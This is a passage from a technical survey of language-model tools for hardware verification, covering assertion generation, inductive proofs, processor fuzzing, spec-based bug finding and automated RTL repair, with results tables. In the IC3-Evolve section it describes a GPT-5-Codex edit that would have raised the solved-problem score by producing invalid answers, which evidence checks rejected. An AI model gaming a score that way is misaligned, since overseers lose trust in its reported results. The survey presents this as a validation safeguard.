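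| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.2% | 5 of 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% |

Claude's assertions had some connection to two thirds of the logic, but their proofs depended on less than a quarter of it, and they caught about one fault in nine. Merging the assertions from three runs raised the best result to 18.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's text puts the peak in the high 20s, but its table does not.)

These figures probably understate what a team could achieve with the same models. Each model wrote a few dozen assertions for thousands of lines of code and could not revise them after seeing the tool's results. An engineer would look for unprotected logic and write more assertions. Müller and colleagues built a workflow that does some of this with Claude Sonnet 5. It rewrites the requirements in a restricted form of English with fixed "given", "when" and "then" parts. A language-model agent then turns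 these into assertions and revises them using coverage reports. They report 2.54 times the formal coverage of other methods, but Wu and colleagues found that higher coverage does not reliably mean that the assertions catch more bugs.

### Comparing assertions with the specification

*SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) is an attempt to measure whether an assertion matches the specification without using trusted RTL. GPT-5 translates the assertion back into an English sentence, then judges three times whether the specification supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and takes the majority verdict. "Contradicts" also covers assertions that are vacuous or have the wrong scope. If the verdict is "contradicts", GPT-5 explains the conflict and rewrites the assertion, up to three times.

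They compared these verdicts with the results of a formal tool on 281 generated assertions:

| GPT-5's verdict | Proved | Refuted by counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Specification supports it | 55 | 23 |
| Specification contradicts it | 46 | 43 |
| Specification leaves it open | 51 | 63 |

Of the 152 assertions the tool proved, GPT-5 classified only 55 as supported by the specification. Imperial and Zheng also give an example of a provable but worthless assertion, which requires a clock signal to have a known value at the moment that clock rises.

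However, the judge makes mistakes. The RTL was a trusted version, so Imperial and Zheng treat the 23 refuted assertions in the first row as errors by GPT-5. These are 29% of the assertions it approved, too many for its approval to replace human review.

The rewriting step was tested on two communication blocks. In one, contradictory assertions fell from 148 to 0, while supported assertions rose by 58 and those left open rose by 90. In the other, contradictory assertions fell from 142 to 6. GPT-5 both guided the rewriting and graded the results, so the improvement partly reflects how well the assertions matched GPT-5's own judgments. Checking whether the assertions catch deliberately planted faults would be a more independent test.

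### Why true properties can be hard to prove

Once a team has the right property, it still has to prove that the design satisfies it. Model checking automatically searches for a reachable state that violates the property, or for a proof that no such state exists. Bounded model checking examines every input sequence up to a fixed length. It finds the queue's bug at 17 cycles, but finding no violation within 100 cycles doesn't rule out one at cycle 101.

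Induction covers sequences of every length in two steps. The prover shows that the property holds after reset, and then that no state satisfying the property can lead to one that violates it. The second step can fail even when the property is true. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, illustrate this with a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders:

| | First route | Second route |
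|---|---|---|
| First cycle | r1 = a + b, r2 = c | r3 = a + c, r4 = b |
| Second cycle | d1 = r1 + r2 | d2 = r3 + r4 |

The property is that d1 always equals d2. A proof by induction must cover every state where they are equal, including one where r1, r2 and r3 are 1 and r4 is 2. In the next cycle, d1 would be 2 and d2 would be 3. The circuit can never reach that state, but the property does not exclude it. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. Adding the helper property r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules it out, and this helper is easy to prove because both sides add the same three inputs.

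A method called k-induction assumes the property has held for k cycles in a row instead of one. Two cycles are enough for this circuit, because any values that came from real inputs in the previous cycle will agree. If the circuit could pause and hold its values indefinitely, no fixed k would be enough.

IC3, one of the most successful algorithms for hardware verification, finds helper properties automatically. When it finds a state that leads to a violation, it checks whether the design can reach that state within a certain number of steps. If the design cannot, IC3 adds a condition that excludes the state and as many similar ones as possible. It then checks whether these conditions still hold over more steps. When the set of conditions is the same for one step count as for the next, it is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds after reset, every step of the design preserves it, and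 it implies the original property.

Standard IC3 builds its conditions from individual bits, so the number of conditions it needs to express r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. An engineer who understands the circuit can write the same fact in one line.

### Helper properties from a language model

CIll asks a language model for that line. The model, ChatGPT-5.2 in the experiments, works as an agent that reads the RTL and proposes helper properties, which the system tests as follows:

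1. Bounded model checking looks for a violation of the helpers for 15 seconds. If it finds one, the model sees the counterexample and revises its proposal.
2. A solver checks whether the helpers exclude the state that blocked the proof.
3. IC3 and k-induction try to prove the original property and all the helpers. While proving each one, IC3 can assume the others. This is not circular if the assumption covers only earlier cycles, because the first violation of any property would then contradict that property's own proof.
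4. If a proof fails, the system removes irrelevant signals from the new counterexample to induction, and the model can look up the values it needs.

A wrong helper wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the engine has to prove the helpers too. The rules also forbid the model from changing the design or the original property, or adding assumptions. An added assumption could exclude the bug, like the assumption about the full queue.

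Su and colleagues tested CIll on three small RISC-V processors, using a public set of 222 checks that the processors follow the instruction-set specification. Conventional model checkers had solved 146 within five hours. CIll solved 43 of the remaining 76, made up of all 5 on NERV and all 38 on PicoRV32. One of the 43 took longer than the time limit. Most of these proofs took between 14 minutes and about four hours and used 2 to 44 helpers. Helpers from one instruction often worked for similar ones. For example, those for a load instruction helped prove the corresponding store instructions in 25 minutes.

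The successful PicoRV32 checks replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations, as the public test set recommends, so they show that the processor handles these instructions properly but not that it multiplies correctly. CIll failed on all eight checks with real multiplication and division because the bit-level engine could not handle 32-bit arithmetic. It also failed on all 33 checks for SERV, a processor that works on one bit at a time. For SERV, the shortest counterexample to a wrong helper can be nearly 100 cycles long, so bounded checking often misses it.

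### Improving the prover itself

A language model can also improve a prover before anyone uses it. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Codex to edit the code of a simple IC3 program over 200 rounds, producing a prover that contains no language model. The edits changed choices that affect speed, such as which state to examine first and how hard to try to generalise a condition. One successful edit stopped the program from repeatedly trying to extend conditions at steps where recent attempts had failed.

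An edit could make the program faster by making it wrong, so each new version had to output evidence for its answers on 100 test problems. If it reported that a property was true, it had to output the invariant, which a separate program checked. If it reported a violation, it had to output the input sequence, which a simulator replayed. One edit would have solved nine more problems and been accepted on score alone, but these checks rejected it because it gave answers that failed validation.

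The table shows how many problems each prover solved within 30 minutes per problem:

| Prover | Public problems used during editing (100) | Other public problems (100) | Industrial problems (302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| Original program with a newer solver | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| rIC3, a recent competition winner | 86 | 89 | 182 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92 | 94 | 225 |

IC3-Evolve also uses the newer solver, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. The gains of 9 and 27 on problems not used in the editing are still substantial. On the industrial problems, the gain came entirely from proofs. IC3-Evolve found 36 violations there and the original program found 39, so a team looking for bugs might want to run both.

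The validation covered only the test problems, so an edit could still cause errors on other designs. A team can guard against this by checking the invariant for each proof it relies on. This check confirms that the proof is valid but not that the property was well chosen, so it would also accept a proof of `full |-> !empty`.

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design produce the same outputs for all inputs. Teams use it to confirm that synthesis has preserved the behaviour of the RTL, without writing separate properties. Zheng and colleagues list it among the tasks to which researchers have applied language models, along with improving the solvers that such checks use. As with CIll, the model can suggest how to search, while a conventional tool determines whether the two versions are equivalent. The check doesn't detect bugs that are already in the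 reference version. For example, a netlist of the faulty queue would pass a check against the faulty RTL and still lose word 17.

### From separate tools to whole workflows

In Saarthi, a 2025 system, several language-model agents plan the verification, write assertions, run a formal tool and review the results. Its reported end-to-end automation rate is roughly 40%. The models behind it are now old, and this rate does not measure how many bugs the assertions would catch.

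The workflow by Müller and colleagues generates the RTL as well as the assertions. Separate agents write the two, but both start from the same restricted-English requirements, so a misreading in those requirements can enter both. The formal tool would then prove that the RTL satisfies the assertions despite the misreading. An engineer can catch the misreading by reviewing the restricted-English requirements, which are easier to read than SystemVerilog.

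### Proof assistants and the specification

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof that a person or an AI system writes, whereas a model checker searches for a proof on its own. Proof assistants can therefore be used to prove results that bit-level engines cannot, such as the correctness of a multiplier of any width. AI systems have become very good at writing such proofs for software. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without specialised tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean, depending on the model and setup. No one appears to have published a comparable set of AI-written proofs for hardware. The software results suggest that AI systems could write them, but a team would first need an accurate model of its RTL in Lean.

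If proofs become easy to produce, deciding what to prove will take up more of the remaining work. In the RISC-V experiments, people had already written the 222 checks before CIll began work on the proofs. They could reuse those checks on many processors because all of them follow the same published instruction set, but a new block with its own interface has no existing set of checks.

Engineers can still shorten the job by generating properties from brief notes. Liu and colleagues describe AutoSVA, a tool that predates language models, which generated 236 properties from 110 lines of notes about which signals formed requests and responses. The notes contained the engineers' knowledge of the interface, and AutoSVA used fixed rules to turn them into properties. A language model could draft such notes from the specification, and an engineer could review 110 lines more carefully than 236 assertions.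 For the queue, a Lean proof could cover every possible number of entries, but someone would still have to decide whether a full queue should accept a word during a read.

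## Has AI found bugs that people had missed?

AI systems have found bugs in open-source processors that neither the designers nor earlier tools had reported. The strongest evidence comes from *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026), in which a general-purpose language model compared two processors with the official specification of the RISC-V instruction set. The comparison revealed 42 previously unknown bugs, and the processors' developers have fixed or confirmed 30 of them. The model also raised 69 false alarms, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

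Researchers test bug-finding tools in three ways. They can plant faults in a design, as in mutation testing, and count how many the tool detects, but the tool may detect real bugs at a different rate. They can also run the tool on old code that contains bugs fixed in later versions. Those bugs are realistic, but people found them without the tool, and the bug reports may be in a language model's training data. Or they can look for new bugs in current code and ask the designers to confirm them. Only a confirmed new bug shows that the tool can find bugs that existing methods missed.

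Even so, a count of new bugs doesn't show how many the tool missed. Ten bugs might be ten of twelve or ten of a thousand. The count also depends on how thoroughly the design was searched before. In *Encarsia* (2025), Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues argue that such counts are a poor way to compare tools, because new bugs become harder to find as a design matures. A better tool may therefore find fewer bugs if it arrives later.

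### How hardware fuzzing works

Much of the evidence on new processor bugs comes from hardware fuzzing, which does not require AI. A typical processor fuzzer repeats four steps:

1. It takes an earlier input, such as a short program, and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or replacing an instruction.
2. It simulates the processor on the new input and records coverage.
3. If the input reached something new, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it discards the input.
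4. It runs the same program on a reference simulator, which follows the instruction set but does not model the circuit. If the registers or memory differ, the fuzzer reports a possible bug.

How a fuzzer defines new behavior affects which inputs it keeps. RFUZZ, an early hardware fuzzer, monitors multiplexers, the circuits that select one of several signals, and keeps an input if it switches a multiplexer that no earlier input had switched. *DIFUZZRTL*, by Hur, Song and colleagues, describes a bug this method can miss. A memory controller receives data from two memories but can forward only one delivery per cycle, so it loses data when both deliver in the same cycle. If earlier inputs have already made each memory deliver separately, every multiplexer has switched, and RFUZZ doesn't keep an input that makes both deliver at once.

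In every cycle, DifuzzRTL records the values of the registers that control the multiplexers, so a new combination of those values counts as new behavior. It ran processors 40 times faster than RFUZZ and reached a vulnerable state 6.4 times faster. It found 16 new bugs, including a division error similar to the Pentium's.

Finding bugs depends as much on the reference simulator as on the test inputs. *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced* compared three processors against the reference simulator Dromajo and found nine bugs without any fuzzing.

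### What the fuzzers found

Later fuzzers changed the feedback or the way they generate programs. TheHuzz, which Kande (2023) summarises, uses several kinds of code coverage at once. *ProcessorFuzz* (2022) tracks the processor's control and status registers and triggered a set of known bugs 1.23 times faster than DifuzzRTL. In *Cascade*, Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi (2024) found that earlier fuzzers generated programs that were too simple or executed only a small fraction of their instructions. Cascade generates more intricate programs and uses no coverage feedback. *SymbFuzz* (2025) adds symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that satisfy a condition, and *SimFuzz* (2026) changes programs a block at a time.

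*Beyond Random Inputs* (2024) describes ChatFuzz, which uses a language model to write the test programs. The counts below are for new bugs in the processors themselves. The figure for Cascade comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2023).

| Source | Fuzzer | Open-source processors | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hur and colleagues | DifuzzRTL | Mor1kx, Rocket, BOOM | 16 |
| Kande | TheHuzz | four RISC-V and OpenRISC designs | 8 |
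| *ProcessorFuzz* | ProcessorFuzz | Rocket, BOOM, BlackParrot | 8 |
| Solt and colleagues | Cascade | several RISC-V designs | 37 |
| *Beyond Random Inputs* | ChatFuzz | Rocket, BOOM | 2 |
| *SymbFuzz* | SymbFuzz | Ibex, CVA6, Rocket, Mor1kx | 14 |
| *SimFuzz* | SimFuzz | Rocket, BOOM, XiangShan | 14 |

The developers confirmed every bug that DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz found. ProcessorFuzz also found a bug in one of the reference simulators. Seven of SimFuzz's bugs have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. HyPFuzz, a successor to TheHuzz, calls a formal tool to reach difficult points. It found three vulnerabilities that TheHuzz could not, according to SETH Lab's *New vulnerabilities detected by HyPFuzz*.

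There is less evidence that learned models make fuzzers better at finding bugs. ChatFuzz reached about 75% condition coverage in under an hour, while leading fuzzers took 30 hours. It reported more than 100 distinct mismatches, but someone had to work out which ones mattered, and they led to only two new bugs. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) surveys hardware fuzzers, including several that use reinforcement learning or language models. Most of the surveyed fuzzers that compare a processor with a reference still need manual analysis.

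Faster coverage may not lead to finding more bugs either. Bölcskei and colleagues studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and traced all of them to either mixed-up signals or faulty conditions. The queue's bug, which has `!full` where `wr_ready` belongs, is a mixed-up signal. Their program, Encarsia, plants such mistakes automatically and uses a formal tool to prove that each one has an effect software could observe. This avoids the harmless mutants that complicate a mutation score.

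In tests with *Encarsia*, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each detected about 42% of the planted bugs, and Cascade detected 40%. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz found the same bugs with coverage feedback switched off. *Encarsia* suggests that almost any input raises coverage in a modern processor, so coverage offers little guidance. The fuzzers missed corner cases such as a full buffer that discards a value, which is the fault in the queue. The tests did not include a fuzzer guided by a language model, which might do better.

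### Checking a processor against its manual

A fuzzer can also miss a bug because the reference simulator leaves out the relevant behaviour. RISC-V processors can have counters for events such as cache misses, and a counter that overflows must eventually raise an interrupt. In XiangShan, a high-performance open-source processor, the overflow signal lasts only one cycle. If software writes to the interrupt register in that same cycle, the write takes priority and the processor loses the interrupt. The two usual reference simulators keep these counters at zero, as the specification allows, so the simulated counters never overflow and comparing the processor with either simulator can't reveal the bug.

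VSpector found this bug by comparing the code with the specification. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, in four stages. The model first extracts individual rules from the specification. For each rule, it then searches the RTL for the code that implements it. Next, it checks whether that code breaks the rule, and it can request more code if needed. Finally, it reviews each suspected violation twice, looking first for exceptions elsewhere in the specification and then for evidence that the situation can arise in the design.

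Jia and colleagues checked 5,685 rules on XiangShan and CVA6, a simpler processor. The first three stages produced 1,083 suspected violations, and the reviews reduced these to 217. Two of the researchers inspected each one and judged 148 to be real. Many had the same cause, so the 148 violations came from 73 distinct bugs. Other people had already reported or fixed 31 of those bugs, which leaves the 42 new ones.

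Of the 69 false alarms, 24 came from applying the specification too strictly and 30 from misreading the code or describing an effect nobody could observe. The other 15 depended on conditions that do not occur in practice, mostly unsupported configurations. The model's final reports were correct 74% of the time on CVA6 but only 55% on XiangShan.

The researchers also ran DiveFuzz, a recent fuzzer, for 24 hours on each processor. It found none of the 42 new bugs and two of the other 31. But the comparison was unequal. VSpector spent an average of 20.5 minutes on each rule, about 1,900 hours in total, although many checks ran in parallel. Other researchers had also already fuzzed versions of both processors, which would have removed some of the bugs that fuzzers find easily.

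VSpector caught only two of the six bugs that DiveFuzz found, missing four known bugs. Six bugs are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, but the misses show that VSpector's list is far from complete. Its reviews also rejected 866 suspected violations that nobody inspected, so some of those may be real bugs. A team would therefore do better to use VSpector alongside the fuzzer than to replace the fuzzer with it.

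VSpector's model fees came to $909, or about $22 for each new bug. The method depends on a long public specification written as precise rules, and few new blocks have one.

Caspia Technologies claims that its AI-assisted security analyzer found 16 bugs in the OpenRISC CPU core in under 60 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm says AI-assisted security analyzer found 16 bugs in OpenRISC CPU core*. The designers would have to confirm these reports before they could count as the same kind of evidence as VSpector's.

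### UCAgent: verifying a whole block

*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), released in March, is designed to automate the whole verification of a block, from reading its specification to reporting failures, whereas VSpector only looks for bugs. The language model writes the tests in Python, the language AutoBench used for its checkers. A tool called Picker converts the design into a Python package, and a library called Toffee provides functions for driving the design's signals and defining coverage.

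The work has 31 stages by default, though one passage of the paper gives 26. The model first lists the functions to verify, then builds the testbench, defines the coverage bins, writes the tests and analyses the failures. A program checks the output of each stage and sends any errors back to the model, which can continue only when the output passes. Engineers can add stages, such as one that builds stand-ins for neighbouring blocks, or pause the process for human review.

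UCAgent also gives each requirement a label with three levels: a group of functions, a function and a specific check. For the queue, these might be "flow control", "write when full" and "with a simultaneous read". The checkers confirm that every label in the list of functions also appears in the coverage bins and in at least one test, and that the bug report mentions every check whose test failed. So the model can't list a requirement and then drop it, but it can still misread one or leave it off the list.

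Wang and colleagues ran the full process on four blocks that people had already verified: a serial port, a floating-point unit, an integer divider and part of an instruction cache. The largest had about 3,500 lines. Runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus took between 40 minutes and three hours. Code coverage exceeded 97% on the divider with all three models, was typically 70 to 80% on the serial port and the floating-point unit, and ranged from 55% to 91% on the cache block.

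Functional coverage was higher, but each model defined its own bins. GPT-5 reached 100% on every block with an average of 73 bins, while Claude defined an average of 137 and had the highest code coverage. A perfect score on fewer bins may mean the model tested less. Writing tests caused most of the failed checks. Claude failed 67 times on the serial port before it succeeded.

The new bugs came from a fifth block, a vector floating-point adder of about 1,300 lines. UCAgent, using Claude, found three previously unknown bugs in how the adder handled special values in two 16-bit number formats, and the labels helped the developers locate and fix them. Nobody had verified this block before. This is good evidence that UCAgent can do useful first-pass verification, but it doesn't show that it finds bugs a verification team would miss.

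UCAgent could not complete the default process on a sixth block, a page-table walker of about 155,000 lines. With an engineer's help, it achieved the expected result within eight hours.

The divider also showed how false alarms can arise. Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeatedly wrote the wrong expected value for −2³¹ divided by −1. The quotient, 2³¹, does not fit in a signed 32-bit number, so the RISC-V specification defines a special result. A test with the wrong value would fail on a correct divider, and UCAgent could report the failure as a bug. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of UCAgent's bug reports were false.

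### False alarms and the cost of checking them

Some tools can look for bugs even earlier, before a testbench exists. FLAG (Ahmad, Tan and colleagues, 2023) needs no failing test and works on unfinished code. It hides one line at a time and has a language model fill it in from the surrounding code and comments. If the new line differs slightly from the original, FLAG marks the original as suspicious. It usually ignores a very different line, since the model has probably written something unrelated, unless a nearby comment explains what the code should do.

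In tests on 121 known defects in C, Python and Verilog, FLAG identified 101 and narrowed the search to between 12% and 17% of the code. It had more trouble with Verilog, where one of the most sensitive settings found 37 of the 44 defects but wrongly marked between a quarter and a third of the lines. An engineer would therefore have to read at least 250 correct lines in a 1,000-line file. The models tested are now obsolete, and newer ones would probably raise fewer false alarms.

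FLAG might still miss the queue's bug. Many queues reject every write when full, so the model could easily generate `wr_en && !full` itself, and FLAG does not mark lines that match the model's version.

*MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with conventional tools to look for security flaws. A supervising agent reads the chip's documentation, lists its security goals and assigns work to six other agents. Three run a simulator, a formal tool and a linter, which checks code against fixed rules. Of the other three, one compares the code with a catalogue of known weaknesses, one looks for lines similar to a known bug, and one looks for lines that differ from the rest.

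The researchers tested MARVEL with GPT-5 on 12 blocks of an OpenTitan chip in which the organisers of a hacking competition had planted vulnerabilities. The 12 blocks contained 39, and MARVEL found 19 of them. It produced 51 reports in all:

| Result of manual review | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 19 |
| Warning: relevant to security but not exploitable | 14 |
| Hallucination: incorrect | 18 |

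Collini and colleagues give a precision of 51%, but this excludes warnings. Counting warnings, only 37% of the reports were vulnerabilities. Half of the 18 hallucinated reports concerned three blocks that contained no planted bugs, which is worrying for use late in a project, when most blocks should have few bugs left. Results also varied widely between blocks, with MARVEL finding every vulnerability in four of them but only one of ten in the controller for the chip's one-time-programmable memory.

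Much of MARVEL's success came from conventional tools. The agent that ran the linter identified and located 10 of the 19 vulnerabilities and contributed to three false reports. The agent that looked for unusual lines identified three and contributed to 11 false reports.

Each run cost about $3 in model fees, so the main expense is the time people spend sorting real bugs from false alarms. Collini and colleagues assume that an engineer needs 20 minutes per report. At that rate, MARVEL's 51 reports would take 17 hours, including six on the hallucinations. VSpector's 217 would take 72 hours, or about an hour for each distinct bug. Without VSpector's two reviews, an engineer would have to check 1,083 reports, which would take 361 hours. The reviews cost only $39 in model fees, so the saving is large if they don't discard many real bugs. Twenty minutes may be too little for a subtle processor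 bug. A team that stops trusting the reports may also start to dismiss correct ones.

### Bugs in commercial chips

Most of this evidence comes from open-source designs, where anyone can read the code and see how the developers respond to a report. Fuzzing has also found flaws in commercial chips, including the Zenbleed vulnerability in AMD's Zen 2 processors. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) reports five significant findings in an Intel processor design already on the market, two of them previously unknown vulnerabilities. It reached only about 16% of the locations it could monitor in the microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. These discoveries show that bugs survive commercial verification, but because they came from fuzzing, they do not show what a language model would have found before manufacture.

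Companies have the records that could answer this question, but they rarely publish them. Collini and colleagues describe a lack of open data in hardware security and consider competition chips the best available source of realistic bugs. A company could run an AI tool on old versions of its own RTL and count how many bugs the tool catches that engineers found only later. This would be a fairer test than using public bugs, because a model is unlikely to have seen private bug reports in training. The company could also count the false alarms and measure how long engineers take to dismiss them.

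## Can AI explain a failure and repair the design?

A failing test shows that something is wrong but rarely shows where. An engineer has to find the faulty logic, work out why it misbehaves, fix it and check the fix. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that debugging takes nearly half of verification engineers' time. Language models can now do much of this work. On 417 real bugs from open-source hardware projects, the best agent tested in spring 2026 repaired 71%. By October, a model with better debugging tools had repaired 80% of a slightly smaller set. Both figures count patches that pass a test, but a patch can pass and still leave the design wrong.

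### From a wrong word back to its cause

In the directed test from the first section, the faulty queue loses word 17 in cycle 17, but the checker reports an error only at the last read, in cycle 33.

To find the cause, an engineer opens the waveform, a recording of each signal's value over time, and works backwards. The last read returned word 1 because nothing had overwritten that entry. Word 17 should have overwritten it in cycle 17, but `do_write` was low because `full` was high. In the same cycle `wr_ready` was high, which contradicts the low `do_write`, and the specification shows that `do_write` is wrong. The engineer replaces `!full` with `wr_ready` in the definition of `do_write`, then reruns the failing test, the rest of the regression and the proofs.

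This search is much harder on a real chip. A software debugger can usually follow a program one statement at a time, but all the circuits in a chip operate at once. The symptom may appear in another module, for example when a consumer stalls while waiting for the lost word. If the consumer reads only once every thousand cycles, the error appears about 16,000 cycles after the fault. *VCDiag* (2025) notes that a waveform can contain millions of data points, many irrelevant to the suspected modules, and that the critical events often occur a few hundred cycles before the failure.

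### Choosing the evidence

The simplest repair loop sends the compiler's and simulator's messages back to the model and asks for new code. *MechMem-RTL* (2026) tested this loop with six models on 48 circuits with memory, and it solved 109 of the 288 model-task pairs. The loop solved 180 when the model was also given records of earlier tool-verified repairs, chosen for a similar failure mechanism. Choosing records from similar tasks instead did not help, and the loop solved 107.

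Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *UVLLM*, give the model a slice of the design containing the suspicious lines. To find these lines, their program starts from an output that differs from the reference model, builds a graph of the signals that feed it, and traces the graph backwards using the input values at the time of the mismatch. GPT-4 Turbo first receives only the signals that were wrong, then the suspicious lines if its early repairs fail. If a patch lowers the share of tests that pass, the program returns to the best earlier version and reports the harmful edit to the model.

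A slice can leave out useful evidence. In the queue, `rd_data` depends on the faulty definition of `do_write` but not on `wr_ready`, which only goes out to the producer. The slice would therefore contain the bug but not the line that contradicts it. UVLLM avoids this problem by also giving the model the full code and the specification.

Engineers also have to decide which part of the waveform to show the AI. *Veri-Sure* (2026) extracts the last five clock cycles before the first failure and checks whether the outputs would match if shifted in time, which reveals off-by-one errors. Five cycles are too few for the queue, where the fault lies 16 cycles before the failure.

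*VeriTrace* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses an inspector agent that chooses which signals to read and over what period, and can request others after reading the values. For the queue, it might first read `rd_data` around cycle 33, find the stale word, and then request `do_write`, `full` and `wr_ready` around cycle 17. A second agent edits the code, and the program keeps the edit only if the number of wrong outputs falls. This rule stops successive edits from making the design steadily worse, but it could reject the first edit of a repair that needs two.

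VeriTrace repaired its own code for the 156 exercises in VerilogEval. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 98.3% of them without the inspector and 100% with it, averaged over three runs. The inspector helped most on three state machines, which VeriTrace solved in at most one of three runs without it.

A failed proof gives the debugger a counterexample instead of a failing test. FVDebug, developed at NVIDIA, turns it into a graph of causes. For the queue assertion that requires `full` to stay high, the graph would begin like this:

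```
full = 0 in cycle 18
  count = 15 in cycle 18
    count = 16 in cycle 17
    do_read = 1 in cycle 17
    do_write = 0 in cycle 17
      full = 1 in cycle 17
```

FVDebug builds the graph by repeatedly querying the formal tool for the signals that caused each value, going back up to 20 cycles by default. A language model (o3-mini in the experiments) then examines each value and has to argue both for and against treating it as suspicious. Arguing both sides matters because every value in the graph above is exactly what the faulty code produces. Without this instruction, the model in one of Bai and colleagues' examples judged a faulty signal normal because it matched the RTL. Next, the model compares several explanations of the failure and writes possible fixes.

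The model's first fix worked for 27 of 38 failed properties, and at least one of five fixes worked for 33. When the model got the same trace as a plain chronological list instead of a graph, those numbers were 24 and 31, so the graph only slightly increased the number of repairs. Bai and colleagues also tried two failures from the CVA6 processor. The explanations for these were less accurate, and the researchers left automatic repair of them to future work.

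### Combining a model with a solver

Older repair programs did not use language models. As *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) recounts, CirFix made random edits and improved them by genetic search, while RTL-Repair turned the repair into constraints for a solver. For the queue, a solver could treat `!full` as unknown and search for an expression that makes the test pass. This method is efficient if the repair fits a prepared template, but it cannot add a missing feature.

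Clover (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sends each part of a repair to a language-model agent or a solver, whichever suits it better. It organises the attempts as a tree, so it can return to a promising earlier attempt instead of building on a bad one. Clover fixed 31 of the 32 bugs in the RTL-Repair benchmark within the time limit. The reported gains imply that the purely traditional baseline fixed about 16 and the language-model baseline about 19. A single attempt by Clover succeeded 87.5% of the time on average.

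Results on planted faults can be even better. In *SparseCraft* (2026), an agent repaired all ten scorable faults that the researchers had injected into working accelerator designs, each at the first attempt and for $1.98 in total. The table shows how differently these systems were tested:

| Source | Faults | Acceptance test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | functional errors among 331 planted errors in small modules | tests, then expert review | 71.9% repaired |
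| Liu and Yu | errors in the system's own code for 156 exercises | the benchmark's testbench | 100% of exercises solved |
| Bai and colleagues | 38 failed properties | a new run of the formal tool | 71.1% with one fix, 86.8% with five |
| Luo and colleagues | 32 bugs in the RTL-Repair benchmark | supplied testbenches | 96.8% repaired |
| *SparseCraft* | 10 planted faults | the project's own series of checks | 100% repaired |

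Most of these designs are small, and the system usually starts with a failing test and the faulty module already identified. Even then, difficulty varies with the kind of logic. UVLLM repaired 95% of functional errors in counters but only 32% in state machines.

### Real bugs in whole projects

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, April 2026) removes these advantages. The benchmark gives an agent a bug report and a project's complete code. The agent has to find the fault and patch it without seeing the test used to check the patch.

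The tasks come from six open-source projects with more than 30,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). Cui and colleagues kept those that the maintainers had accepted and linked to a reported issue, then filtered out large rewrites and new features. A language-model agent removed changes to documentation, build scripts and similar files. Another agent wrote a test for each remaining bug. The test had to fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, and people reviewed the tasks that met this requirement. Because many of the original bug reports were incomplete, a third agent rewrote them, and an automated review checked for hints that gave away the fix. This left 417 tasks.

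Seven models attempted every task through four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Kimi CLI and OpenHands. Each had up to six hours and 500 steps per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Model | OpenTitan (245) | Ibex (35) | CVA6 (35) | Caliptra (16) | XiangShan (54) | Rocket Chip (32) | All (417) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 32 | 34 | 15 | 37 | 20 | 295 (70.7%) |
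| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 29 | 30 | 14 | 36 | 19 | 284 (68.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152 | 29 | 30 | 13 | 36 | 18 | 278 (66.7%) |
| GLM 5.1 | 152 | 26 | 28 | 11 | 29 | 17 | 263 (63.1%) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 118 | 22 | 30 | 9 | 25 | 15 | 219 (52.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 116 | 22 | 24 | 13 | 28 | 14 | 217 (52.0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 106 | 19 | 28 | 10 | 22 | 14 | 199 (47.7%) |

Forty-five of the tasks were not solved by any model. The models' scores also varied more than they do on SWE-bench Verified, a similar benchmark of bugs in Python software, where all the models with published scores got between 73% and 81%.

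The size of a project explains little of its difficulty. Rocket Chip, a generator of RISC-V systems, has 47,000 lines of code and OpenTitan has 1.5 million, yet GPT-5.4 solved about the same share of bugs in both. Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to the types of bug. More than 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs are configuration and integration errors, about twice the share in the other projects, and the symptoms of such errors often point to the wrong module. Most bugs in Ibex and CVA6 are deviations from the RISC-V specification, and most in XiangShan are logic errors. The benchmark results are not broken down by bug type, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

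The failed attempts went wrong in three main ways:

- **Wrong place.** On an Ibex bug in the reporting of illegal instructions, agents kept editing the controller, where the symptom appeared. The fault was in the stage that fetches instructions.
- **Wrong behaviour.** Some patches updated one side of a handshake but not the other, or left old state behind after the processor had discarded an instruction.
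- **Incomplete change.** On an OpenTitan register bug, several agents corrected the RTL but not the register description and the generated files that have to match it.

The Claude models relied almost entirely on reading the code and rarely ran a simulation. Sonnet averaged 19 tool calls and $0.26 per task, compared with 78 calls and $1.81 for GPT-5.4. Reading was enough for most bugs, but Cui and colleagues found that the Claude patches often failed on handshakes and leftover values that show up only when the design runs.

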